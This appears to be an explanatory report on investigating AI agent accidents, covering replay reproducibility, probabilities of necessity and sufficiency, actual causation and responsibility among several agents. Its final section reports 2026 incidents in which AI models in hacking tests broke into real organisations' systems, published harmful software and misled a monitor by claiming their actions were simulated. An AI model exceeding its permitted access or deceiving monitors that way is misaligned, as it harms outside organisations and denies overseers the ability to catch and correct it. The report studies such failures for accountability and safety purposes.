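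The runs could not be reproduced exactly because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of its additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from that token. The same request can therefore get a different reply depending on how busy the server is.

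For an agent, the text that changes may be an action, such as a tool call. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which two of 188 requests for a tool call produced a different call when only the batch changed. That is about 1%, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task.

The remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version with an average slowdown of 34%. This version also reproduces random draws at temperatures above zero if the user supplies a seed. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Companies rarely use such methods for ordinary customers, perhaps partly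 because a single request can slow down everyone else's. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed exact reproducibility cut the output of its whole batch by 56%.

Qi and colleagues avoid most of this delay by protecting only the request that needs it. They give it the same position and dimensions in every batch, which in one version adds less than 1% to the response time. The guarantee covers only one combination of hardware, software and batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of processors can change a model's replies, so an investigator may need the same equipment as well as the same model.

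An investigator who rents access to a model can't control any of this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests, with the same seeds, to a model hosted by another company. None of the four replies they could compare matched the original, whereas a server they ran themselves reproduced all 34 replies. Four replies is a very small sample, and the hosting company may have ignored the seeds, but a customer can't check whether it did.

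Switching on the remedy after an accident also does not guarantee a match with the original run. The investigator would get the same text every time, but it might not be the text that the ordinary server would have produced on the day. The steps before the disputed one are less of a problem, because the investigator can copy their text from the trace. *Repair or Resample?*, a 2026 study of failed runs by teams of agents, reproduced the earlier steps exactly this way in all 1,608 attempts, yet the failure did not always recur.

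### How quickly two runs drift apart

Small differences in text can quickly lead to different actions. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding agents partway through their tasks, using the same model at temperature zero. On one setup, 90–96% of the restarted runs took different actions from the original. On another, which used a larger model compressed differently, about half did. The environment probably didn't cause these differences, since 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated actions returned the same success or error code as before.

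None of the 359 restarts changed whether the agent solved its task. This is limited evidence that restarts don't affect outcomes, because the agents solved at most 3% of the tasks, so almost every run was going to fail whatever the agent did differently.

Changing the prompt changes the model's probabilities, so the runs diverge even on a perfectly reproducible server. How quickly they diverge depends on how the investigator pairs the random draws. Mahale's simulation, introduced in the refund case, compared reusing the same random number with maximal coupling, the best possible pairing.

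Maximal coupling keeps the original token if the new prompt makes it at least as probable as before. If the token's probability has fallen, say from 0.3 to 0.1, the method keeps it one time in three and otherwise switches to a token that has become more probable. Reusing the random number works less well because changing one token's probability shifts the section of every later token in the list, so the same number may land on a different token.

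The last two columns extend Mahale's results to ten tokens, on the simplifying assumption that the two sets of probabilities differ by the same amount at every token:

| Probability that moves to other tokens | Same token, maximal coupling | Same token, reused number | Ten tokens the same, maximal coupling | Ten tokens the same, reused number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
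| 18% | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.0001 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.006 | 0.000003 |

These figures come from invented probabilities for 32 tokens, not from a language model. Only the results for maximal coupling apply to other cases, because they equal 1 minus the probability that moves. The results for the reused number depend on details of the simulation. When Mahale produced an 18% difference in another way with the same 32 tokens, the agreement was 0.60 instead of 0.41. Real text should also drift unevenly, because at many points a model is almost certain of the next token whatever the prompt.

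Keeping the rerun close to the original run does not make a pairing more likely to be right. In the refund case, maximal coupling and Gumbel-max give the same probability of necessity, which is the one most favourable to the supplier. An investigator who chooses maximal coupling only to keep the runs close would therefore favour the supplier.

### What the record must hold

Much of what an investigator needs for a replay exists only while the agent is running. Mahale's specification for agent records sorts the requirements into cumulative levels:

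| Level | What the record holds | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A general description of the system, plus whatever events the company chooses to log | Monitor the system as a whole |
| L1 | The order of the steps, which step used which result, the type of each step, its inputs and outputs, and the rule that defines the outcome | Reconstruct what happened |
| L2 | The source of every random draw, the model's probabilities, the exact software and hardware, the outside data each tool read and when, and which tools have real effects | Change one step and re-run the rest with the same luck |

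A further level, L3, covers records that must withstand a dispute, for example by requiring companies to keep them longer. Mahale considers the step from L1 to L2 the important one, because most monitoring software already provides L1. An L1 record shows that the refund agent looked up the order, decided and paid, but nobody can use it to test whether the agent would have refused under a different prompt with the same random draws.

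The L2 requirement for random draws would have prevented the fault in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots. Mahale wants the program to compute each draw from the run's identity, the step number and the repetition number. A copy restored at step 12 would then get the draw for step 12, however many draws the live run had already made. This takes no extra work if designers build it in from the start, but nobody can add it after an accident. It covers only randomness that the program generates, so the record must also include outside events, such as a real payment service timing out.

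The model's probabilities take the most storage. At two bytes for each of 100,000 possible tokens, the probabilities for a 1,000-token reply would need about 200 megabytes. An investigator who can run the same model reproducibly could recompute them instead. That may be impossible with a hosted model, so the customer would have to save them during the run, if the hosting company provides them at all.

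The investigator uses the list of tools with real effects to identify which ones to block during a replay, and Mahale requires the record to show that they were blocked. Otherwise a reader might mistake a result from a run with a blocked tool for one from a complete run.

### Measuring the replay error

Even a full L2 record may lack something that nobody thought to include. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask investigators to publish a "replay certificate", which measures how often an unaltered replay agrees with a reference run. The reference must be the live run or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps, because copies of one snapshot can share a fault. The investigator should set the required level of agreement in advance and show that the check can detect errors.

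That last test only covers what is in the snapshot. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made 45 small changes to the contents of their snapshots, and the hashes revealed all 45, but hashes could not reveal the missing stream position because the snapshots never included it. In AppWorld, they found that restoring the database files had no effect at first. The program kept using a version in its memory and showed no error message.

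A perfect score on a small test is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 24 states had been a random sample of all possible states, matching all 24 would have been compatible with a mismatch rate of up to 14%.

Mahale adds a rule that nobody should report an effect smaller than the replay error, which the investigator measures by replaying the run with nothing altered. Suppose the wrongful refund disappears in 4% of these replays, and in 3% of replays with a reworded greeting in the prompt. The rewording has no measurable effect, since the refund disappears about as often without it.

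Larger errors can affect a verdict. Suppose the refund disappears in 30% of unaltered replays and in 60% of replays with a safer prompt. An expert who reported only the 60% figure would suggest that the original prompt was probably a cause. But up to half of those refunds might have disappeared without the change, so the safer prompt may have made the difference in as few as 30% of replays, below the more-likely-than-not threshold.

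### When the same odds are enough

Estimating how likely a harm was from a certain point onward doesn't require an exact replay. An investigator can restart the agent at that point many times with fresh random draws. The restarted runs need to have the same odds as the original, but they don't have to repeat its actions. In one of Liu and Lu's cases, two copies of a run made the same request for a password reset but stored different reset codes. An exact comparison counts that as a mismatch, although either code would have worked equally well.

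In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used restarts of this kind to find where coding agents had gone wrong. They took 47 failed runs, restarted the agent from many points in each, and measured its chance of success after each point, using about 331 restarts per run. They also used four AI models to mark the first mistake in each run. At about two thirds of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. The step where it fell most was marked in only 7 of the models' 188 answers. Replaying the continuations exactly would not have added to this finding.

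Matching odds are also enough to establish how often an agent causes a harm, or whether a safer prompt would make the harm rarer. They can settle some individual cases too. In the refund case, they are enough if the safer prompt cuts the refund rate from 30% to 10%, but not if it cuts the rate only to 20%. They can't show what would have happened with the same luck, or how much of a step's effect passed through later steps.

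The investigator still has to check that the refund rate is the same from the snapshot as from a separately rebuilt state. If the rate is near 30%, confirming this to within about five percentage points takes some 650 runs from each state. Every run needs its own seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's five copies shared a seed and all did the same thing, so they would have counted as one run.

The starting point must also be right. Shen and colleagues repeated the recorded commands of each run and compared every result with the original, and 70 of 94 runs passed. Most of the other 24 printed values that change from one run to the next. The researchers dropped all 24, but someone investigating a single accident can't replace the run that caused it.

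## A factory accident involving several AI agents

Even an investigator who can replay an accident perfectly can clear every agent that contributed to it. Suppose two AI planners can both send commands to a robot arm in a factory. Each tells the arm to speed up while a worker is within reach, and the arm injures the worker. Either command alone would have caused the injury. The investigator deletes planner A's command and replays the accident, but the arm still hits the worker because of planner B's command. Deleting only B's command gives the same result. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore 0 for each planner, although the worker would have been safe if neither had sent its command.

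This is overdetermination, in which each of two or more causes is enough to produce the harm alone. More data would not help, because both PNs are correct. The but-for test changes one thing at a time, so it misses the causes of a harm that could have been prevented only by changing two things at once.

### Backup commands and missing halts

Preemption causes a similar problem. Suppose the arm obeys only the first command it receives. A's command arrives first, and the arm hits the worker. B's arrives half a second later, and the arm ignores it. If A had sent nothing, the arm would have obeyed B and hit the worker anyway, so PN for A's command is again 0, even though that command plainly produced the injury. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but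 Billy's would have done so a moment later.

Failing to send a command can also cause harm. Suppose a supervising agent is meant to halt the arm whenever a sensor detects a person, but fails to. A halt would have prevented the injury, so PN for the omission is 1. But a halt from anyone else with access to the controls would have prevented it too, so the but-for test counts their omissions as causes as well. To narrow down these causes, an investigator needs a rule about whose job it was to act.

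Omissions can be overdetermined too. Suppose the arm stops only if two supervisors both send a halt, and neither does. One halt alone would not have stopped the arm, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0 for each omission. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, describe the same pattern in a plan that requires two tasks, neither of which anyone performs.

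### Holding some facts as they were

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause to deal with such cases, and Halpern modified it in 2015. The definition uses a causal model, with variables and equations. The suspected cause, X, is one or more variables with the values they actually had. X is an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the harm both occurred.
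2. There is a set of other variables, W, such that the harm would not have occurred if X had been different and everything in W had kept its actual value. W can be empty.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When X is a single variable and W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

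In the preemption case, W contains the fact that the arm did not carry out B's command. If the investigator removes A's command and holds that fact fixed, the worker is safe, so A's command is an actual cause. B's command is not, because the arm had already obeyed A.

In the overdetermination case, holding facts fixed does not show that either command was a cause by itself, because both took effect. Only removing both prevents the injury, so the actual cause is the pair of commands, and each command is "part of a cause".

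Earlier versions of the definition also let the investigator change other variables from their actual values, for example by imagining that B had stayed silent. Each command then counts as a cause by itself, but these versions also gave strange results. If one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory, yet under the earlier versions they become causes if a third candidate joins the ballot and gets no votes. The 2015 version avoids this result.

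The verdict still depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose B's lawyer adds a variable for "the arm sped up because of B's command alone". Since A had also sent a command, this variable was false. If the investigator holds it at false and removes A's command, the worker is safe. A's command is now an actual cause by itself, and B's is no longer part of one. Halpern gives a forest-fire example with the same structure and considers this dependence an advantage, because the added variable shows which details matter to the person who built the model. In a lawsuit, however, A's lawyer should demand evidence that the arm worked that way, since the new equations are the same as those for preemption.

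### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Lawyers use the NESS test for these cases, which Richard Wright proposed in a 1985 article on tort law. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually existed. In the overdetermination case, A's command is a sufficient set by itself, and it is necessary to that set because the set contains nothing else. A's command therefore counts as a cause, and B's does for the same reason.

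The NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition often agree. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test is equivalent to an earlier form of the definition. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proves a similar result for the 2015 form, but only for accidents in which adding a command never makes anyone safer, so it assumes monotonicity for every command. To meet this condition, it treats a missing halt as an event that contributes to the harm.

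For example, suppose the worker is injured if planner A speeds up the arm and agent C switches off a sensor, or if planner B sends its own command. Suppose also that all three agents act. The sufficient sets are A with C, and B alone. Preventing the injury would require stopping B and either A or C, so the actual causes are A with B, and C with B. Each agent's action passes the NESS test and is part of an actual cause.

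Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives counterexamples to the NESS test, says that the Halpern–Pearl definition handles most of them but fails on two types of case, and proposes a third definition. Beckers also argues that causing a harm is not enough for moral responsibility. For example, a hotel guest who causes a short circuit by turning on a light could not have known that it would happen. On this account, an agent is responsible only if it caused the harm and believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. For the planners, that would depend on what information each had about the worker.

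### From yes or no to a probability

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer once the facts are known, but an investigator may be unsure of the facts. Suppose the evidence leaves a 60% chance that both commands took effect and a 40% chance that only A's did because a lock blocked B's. The investigator can apply the definition to each possibility and average the answers, weighted by these probabilities.

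The same averaging works for a graded measure called the degree of responsibility. Alechina and colleagues define it as 1/k, where k is the number of variables in X plus the number in W, for the smallest combination that shows the command to be part of a cause. If both commands took effect, X contains two commands and W is empty, so each planner's degree is 1/2. If only A's took effect, A's degree is 1 and B's is 0. The average over the possibilities is the degree of blame, although it involves no judgement about fault:

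| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| PN | 0.4 | 0 |
| Probability of being a cause or part of one | 1 | 0.6 |
| Degree of blame | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Under a more-likely-than-not standard, a court would clear both planners if it used PN, but would find that both contributed if it used actual causation.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. The bank refuses a loan to Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have refused her because she is a woman. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore 0 for both her gender and her credit. But Alice never failed a credit check. If the investigator holds that fact fixed, Alice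 would have got the loan as a man, so her gender is an actual cause of the refusal. Her credit is not an actual cause, whatever the investigator holds fixed.

In a second version, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. It lends to 90% of women who pass and to 5% of men who fail. The chance that Alice would have got the loan then depends on what the analyst changes and what stays fixed:

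| Changed | Held fixed | Chance of a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | nothing | 0.045 |
| Gender | whether she failed a check | 0.71 |
| Credit | nothing | 0.18 |
| Credit | whether she failed a check | 0 |
| Both | nothing | 0.90 |
| Both | whether she failed a check | 0.71 |

The 0.71 for gender is the sum of two parts, 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05. There is a 70% chance that the bank would check a man but not Alice. In that case she has not failed a check, so a man in her position would get the loan. There is also a 20% chance that the bank would check either of them. In that case Alice has failed the check, and a man who failed it would have a 5% chance of getting the loan.

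With nothing held fixed, credit seems to matter four times as much as gender. Urbaniak and colleagues correct this by averaging over the rows. They give each row a weight of one sixth and score a feature by adding up the weighted values of the rows that change that feature, which gives 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit. Their worked example then multiplies both scores by two thirds, giving 0.263 and 0.199. Their formal definition does not seem to require this step, and gender ranks first with or without it.

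These scores can rank causes but, like Shapley shares, are not probabilities of causation. The 0.71 in the second row would be a better guide for a court. The scores also depend on how the analyst weights the rows. About 90% of credit's score comes from the two rows that also change gender. The method needs a complete causal model, including every probability in it. An investigator could estimate some of these probabilities by replaying the agents many times, but would have to assume the rest.

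### How long the search takes

To find every actual cause, an investigator may have to test every combination of changing each variable, holding it fixed or leaving it alone. With 17 variables, there are about 129 million combinations. An exact search by Urbaniak and colleagues, run on inexpensive hardware, exceeded its one-hour limit at that size. Their own method samples combinations instead of trying them all. It handled at least 73 variables, and it identified the right causes 85% of the time in models with as many as 89. However, sampling can miss a cause that only a rare combination reveals.

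Alechina and colleagues show that, in accidents where monotonicity holds, a computer can quickly check whether something is an actual cause. Computing its degree of responsibility is still NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow as the model grows.

### Signed commands and separate findings

Audita, the system Du and Chen built, combines this definition with a secure record. Each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key. Each message contains the command, the earlier messages that prompted it, and the effect the agent intends. The system seals the messages in batches, so anyone can detect later changes. After an accident, the investigator defines the harm, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person, and Audita traces the messages that led to it.

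Audita then checks whether each command's intended effect occurred and contributed to the harm, and drops the commands that fail this check. In the preemption case it drops B's command, which raises A's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 1. The degree is 1/2 with B's command still in the model because the investigator has to hold one fact fixed to show that A's command mattered.

The check can also distinguish between accidents that look the same from the messages in their logs. In one pair of accidents, either of two commands was enough to cause the harm, but in one of the accidents a lock kept the second command from reaching the machinery.

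Audita gives the remaining commands a grade of 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| and |W| are the numbers of variables in X and W. This is the degree of responsibility that Alechina and colleagues use. Audita then replays the accident without the suspected commands and reports them as a cause only if the harm disappears or becomes sufficiently less likely. If an agent contributed to several causes, it gets the highest of their grades.

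Finally, Audita reports separately which duties each agent had, whether it breached them, whether it caused the harm and how bad the harm was. It calls an agent culpable only if the agent breached a duty and has a grade above zero:

| Accident | Agent | Grade | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, each enough | each planner | 1/2 | no |
| | dispatcher that passed them on | 1 | no |
| Missing halt | supervisor that sent no halt | 1 | yes |
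| | agent whose command moved the robot | 1 | no |
| Bad order passed down a chain | agent that introduced the error | 1 | yes |
| | agents that passed it on | 1 | no |
| Dangerous command halted, later command causes harm | agent whose command was halted | 0 | yes |
| | agent that sent the later command | 1 | no |

The dispatcher in the first accident only passed on the planners' requests, but its grade is 1, twice theirs, because removing its one command would have prevented the injury. Audita marks such agents as conduits. Unlike jurors' percentages, the grades are not shares of fault, so they need not add up to 1. In this accident they add up to 3, including a 1 for the robot's own controller.

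### What the test results show

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models that solved school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined their answers and another that verified the result. The researchers inserted errors and compared each method's grades with an answer key. A lower score is better:

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Audita, without the correct maths answers | 0.159 |
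| Audita, with the correct maths answers | 0.170 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, without duties | 0.408 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |

The judge did badly mainly because it could name only one culprit. In 138 of the 145 failures, the answer key listed both the solver that made the mistake and the agent that should have caught it when combining the answers. Audita's advantage over changing one step at a time came from its duty findings, since it did no better without them.

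The other test was CulpaBench, a set of accidents in a simulated factory with several robots. Audita made no errors on any of the five main types of accident, while language-model judges had average errors of 0.30 to 0.34. In 300 further accidents, an outside event caused the harm and no agent was to blame. Audita blamed no agent in these cases, but the judges blamed one every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. The judges may have failed partly because they were older models, since the main model in the study, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024.

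Audita's perfect scores on CulpaBench can't show that its grades are the right ones, because the answer key uses the same definition of responsibility as Audita. The scores do suggest that Audita computes its grades correctly, since Du and Chen wrote separate programs for the two. Someone who thinks a dispatcher should not score higher than the planners would reject both Audita's answer and the key. The key for the maths test likewise includes duties, which favours a method that considers them. The accidents with no culprit are better evidence, since blaming nobody would be right under any sensible definition.

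CulpaBench's preemption case is also easier than the one with the two planners. In it, a supervisor halts a dangerous command, and a later command causes the injury. If nobody had sent the later command, the halted one would not have caused the injury instead, so the but-for test gives the right answer. Testing by changing one step at a time produced no errors on these accidents.

None of the 42 public records of robot accidents that Du and Chen collected to guide the design describes an overdetermined accident. When several failures contributed to an accident in those records, all of them were necessary, so each would pass the but-for test. Missing safeguards were much more common. In 11 records, for example, someone had bypassed a safety guard, failed to lock out a machine or left it unsupervised. Overdetermination may be more common among AI agents, since copies of one model can make the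 same mistake at the same time, but Du and Chen give no data on this.

The choice of duties matters more than the grades. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, 69.8% of the findings on culpability flipped. Audita can check conduct against a duty, but somebody has to write the duty first. If a tribunal accepted the company's own list of duties, the company would decide much of the case in advance.

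Duties also cannot cover every mistake. An agent may follow all its rules, reason consistently and still reach a wrong answer that injures someone. Audita reports that such an agent caused the harm but doesn't find it culpable. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused harm.

### When the assumptions fail

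Audita's guarantees hold only if the investigator can replay the system exactly, agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key.

Agent runs often cannot be replayed exactly, as the faulty copies showed. When another company hosts the model, Audita can only estimate how much a change reduces the risk. On Who&When, whose logs cannot be replayed, a reduced version of Audita picked the right agent in 41% of cases, compared with 41–51% for language-model judges.

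To test the assumption about recorded messages, Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination to unrecorded channels. This hid 15.7% of the responsibility on average. Audita did not assign blame wrongly as a result, but it could miss agents that had contributed.

Forged messages framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts on an unsigned copy of the record, but had no effect on the signed record. Audita can't prevent deletions, but it reports them and widens the range of possible grades. If someone deletes one of two redundant commands, the other planner's grade becomes a range from 1/2 to 1, because that planner might have acted alone.

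Signatures do not protect against an agent that misbehaves under its own name. Suppose an attacker's agent sends a harmful command only after another agent sends a routine message. Without the routine message the worker would have been safe, so the innocent agent's PN and grade are both 1. In 600 tests of this attack and a related one, the innocent agent's grade always rose to 1, but Audita never classified it as culpable, because it had breached no duty. A tribunal that considered only causation would lack this protection against framing.

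The calculation time also roughly doubles with each additional interacting command. Audita took 0.92 seconds for 8 commands, 15 seconds for 12 and 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 20 commands would take over an hour and 30 would take nearly seven weeks. Du and Chen have not tested the system on real robots, and it does not cover harms that build up gradually rather than occurring at a single moment.

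### Measuring what the group did

An adversary could exploit overdetermination on purpose. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, warn of "attribution laundering", in which someone spreads a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them changes nothing. They propose a measure for the whole group, the synergy residual:

residual = [v(all) − the sum of v(each agent)] / v(all)

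Here v is the amount by which removing the agents in question reduces the probability of harm. If the harm was certain with them present, v is the probability that removing them prevents it.

For the two redundant planners, v(all) is 1 and v is 0 for each planner, so the residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. Now suppose two agents act in series, so that the harm needed both. Removing either prevents it, v is 1 for each, and the residual is (1 − 2)/1 = −1. Other measures treat the two accidents differently:

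| | Two redundant planners | Two agents in series |
|---|---|---|
| PN of each agent | 0 | 1 |
| Audita's grade for each | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley share of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Synergy residual of the group | 1 | −1 |

A residual near 1 means that the group caused the harm even though no single member made the difference. With ten redundant planners, the residual stays at 1, while Audita's grade for each planner falls to 1/10.

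The residual is easy to hide, however. If a dispatcher and a robot controller pass on the two planners' commands, removing either the dispatcher or the controller prevents the injury. The sum for the four agents is then 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and the residual is −1, the same as for two agents in series. An adversary could therefore disguise redundant agents by sending their commands through a relay. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed groups or calibrated it against known cases. They have not yet built the design they propose. They also note that engineers often add redundant agents for reliability, which would look like laundering.

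Sardianos and colleagues disagree with Du and Chen about whether a degree of responsibility fits the 2015 definition. Hana Chockler and Halpern's original formula, from 2004, was 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other variables that one must change before the suspected cause makes a difference. Planner A makes a difference only if B is silent, so k is 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Sardianos and colleagues argue that this formula can't apply to the 2015 definition, because that definition never gives other variables values they did not have. They report the size of W instead and do not call it a degree of responsibility.

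They are right about the old formula, but Audita uses a replacement that Alechina and colleagues had already published in 2017. The new formula counts the variables in X as well as those in W, and it also gives each redundant planner a responsibility of 1/2. However, Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Saxena and colleagues in which no formal measure consistently matched human judgements of responsibility.

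Courts hold companies rather than individual agents responsible, which can remove the difficulty. If one company supplied both planners, the court can ask what would have happened with neither planner. The worker would have been safe, so PN for the company's planners together is 1, however many redundant copies it ran. If the planners came from different companies, PN is 0 for each company, and the court would need the NESS test or an actual-cause analysis to find that either had contributed.

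## AI models that broke into outside systems during tests

Neither planner in the factory accident passes the but-for test, although together they caused the injury. The but-for test is too permissive for a series of 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real organisations' systems during safety tests. So much went wrong in those incidents that almost every suspected cause passes.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 runs from its own records. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a model had broken into outside systems in six of them. It found a seventh in August and published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity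 incidents*, in September.

All seven runs were hacking exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The same outside supplier built all the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did:

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
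| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
| An unreleased research model | Lost contact with its target and broke into another organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, tried to give up, then attacked outside systems | It used up its computing budget |

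### Many causes, each necessary

Four causes are obvious candidates. The evidence for each is strongest in the Mythos 5 run:

| Suspected cause | Evidence that the break-in needed it |
|---|---|
| The open connection | On a sealed network, the model could not have reached an outside system |
| The statement that there was no internet access | In re-runs with an added line identifying the site as real, the model never published the software there |
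| The model's disregard of contrary evidence | At the same point in the run, two other models held back every time |
| Missing supervision | Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run, reliably catch such behaviour |

The probability of necessity (PN) could therefore be near 1 for all four, so the four values could add up to almost 4. Anthropic believes both that none of the incidents would have happened on an isolated network and that the models behaved badly, and these two findings are compatible.

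On the third cause, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. But correcting the model's stated belief was not enough to change its behaviour. At one point, adding evidence that the site was real raised the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but had no significant effect on what it did next. Only an unambiguous statement that the site was real changed its behaviour.

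The causes also differ between incidents. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In re-runs from the point where it found the company, it acted against the company's site 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%), but a notice forbidding access reduced it to 23% and a firm note from the operator to 0%. In those runs, the probability of necessity (PN) is probably low for the false statement about the internet, and it is near 1 for the lack of clear limits.

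Another cause was that some models had no way to give up. The research model could not finish its task because its target had shut down automatically. When Anthropic re-ran that part with an option to abandon the task without penalty, the model took that option within four turns every time.

The PN for missing supervision depends on which kind of supervision is used for comparison. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it was misled by the model's written claims that everything was simulated. With those claims removed, it flagged about 50%. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three of the main incidents, but they would also have stopped the exercises almost at once, since the models were instructed to hack. A PN of 1 relative to those safeguards is therefore not very informative, because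 cancelling the tests would also have prevented the incidents.

### Putting another model in the same position

Anthropic also restored three of the runs to a point just before a harmful step and let other models choose the next action. If the original model goes ahead in a share p of these re-runs and its replacement in a share q, PN for the choice of model at that step lies between 1 − q/p and (1 − q)/p, with an upper limit of 1. The published charts give these approximate results for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1:

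| Run | Original model went ahead | Opus 5 went ahead | PN compared with Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 went ahead | PN compared with Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 77% | 0% | 1 | 15% | 0.81–1 |
| Research model | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | about 0 | 25% | about 0.75 |
| Opus 4.7 | 83% | 52% | 0.37–0.58 | 18% | 0.78–0.99 |

An expert who compared the research model with Opus 5 would conclude that the choice of model made no difference at that step, but it probably did make a difference when the comparison is with Mythos 5.1. For Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, PN could be above or below one half.

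These figures cover a single action, and a model that did not take it might have done so a turn later. The replacement model also continued from a long record of another model's choices. Anthropic therefore built a simulated exercise that every model started from the beginning and could solve only by going outside the permitted area. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. From these rates, PN for using Mythos 5 instead of Opus 5 is between 0.62 and 0.84.

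### Adding one failure to a safe test

When many causes have a high PN, PN doesn't show which was the most dangerous, but the probability of sufficiency (PS) can help. To estimate PS, the investigator starts with a test in which nothing is wrong, with a sealed network, accurate instructions, a careful model and live monitoring, then adds one failure and counts how often a break-in follows.

PS is easier to determine here. If break-ins happen in a share p of runs with the failure and a share q of runs without it, PS lies between (p − q)/(1 − q) and p/(1 − q), again with an upper limit of 1. In a safe test q is 0, so both limits equal p, and PS is identified as the break-in rate in runs with the failure.

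Nobody has published a full set of such tests, but existing results suggest what they might show:

| Failure added to a safe test | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Open connection | Six break-ins in 141,006 runs, with other failures also present |
| False statement about the internet | None, though a sealed network leaves nothing outside to attack |
| Reckless model | In simulated tasks that required crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in 0% |
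| No supervision | None, and again nothing outside is in reach |

On a sealed network, the false statement and the lack of supervision should each have a PS near 0. A reckless model could have a much higher PS if it broke out of the network, as OpenAI's agents did. However, Anthropic measured attempts, and how many would succeed depends on how well the network is sealed.

The 141,006 runs are a poor basis for estimating the probability of sufficiency (PS) for the open connection, because they include every run in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained access. Six break-ins in that total is about one in 23,500, but the rate among runs with a live connection may be much higher. If PS were one in 23,500, an investigator would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in. After 150 runs with no break-ins, a rate of up to 2% would still be plausible.

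Because the safeguards back one another up, PS could be near 0 for each failure alone. The investigator would then have to test the failures in combination. Four failures have 16 combinations, which would take 2,400 runs at 150 runs each.

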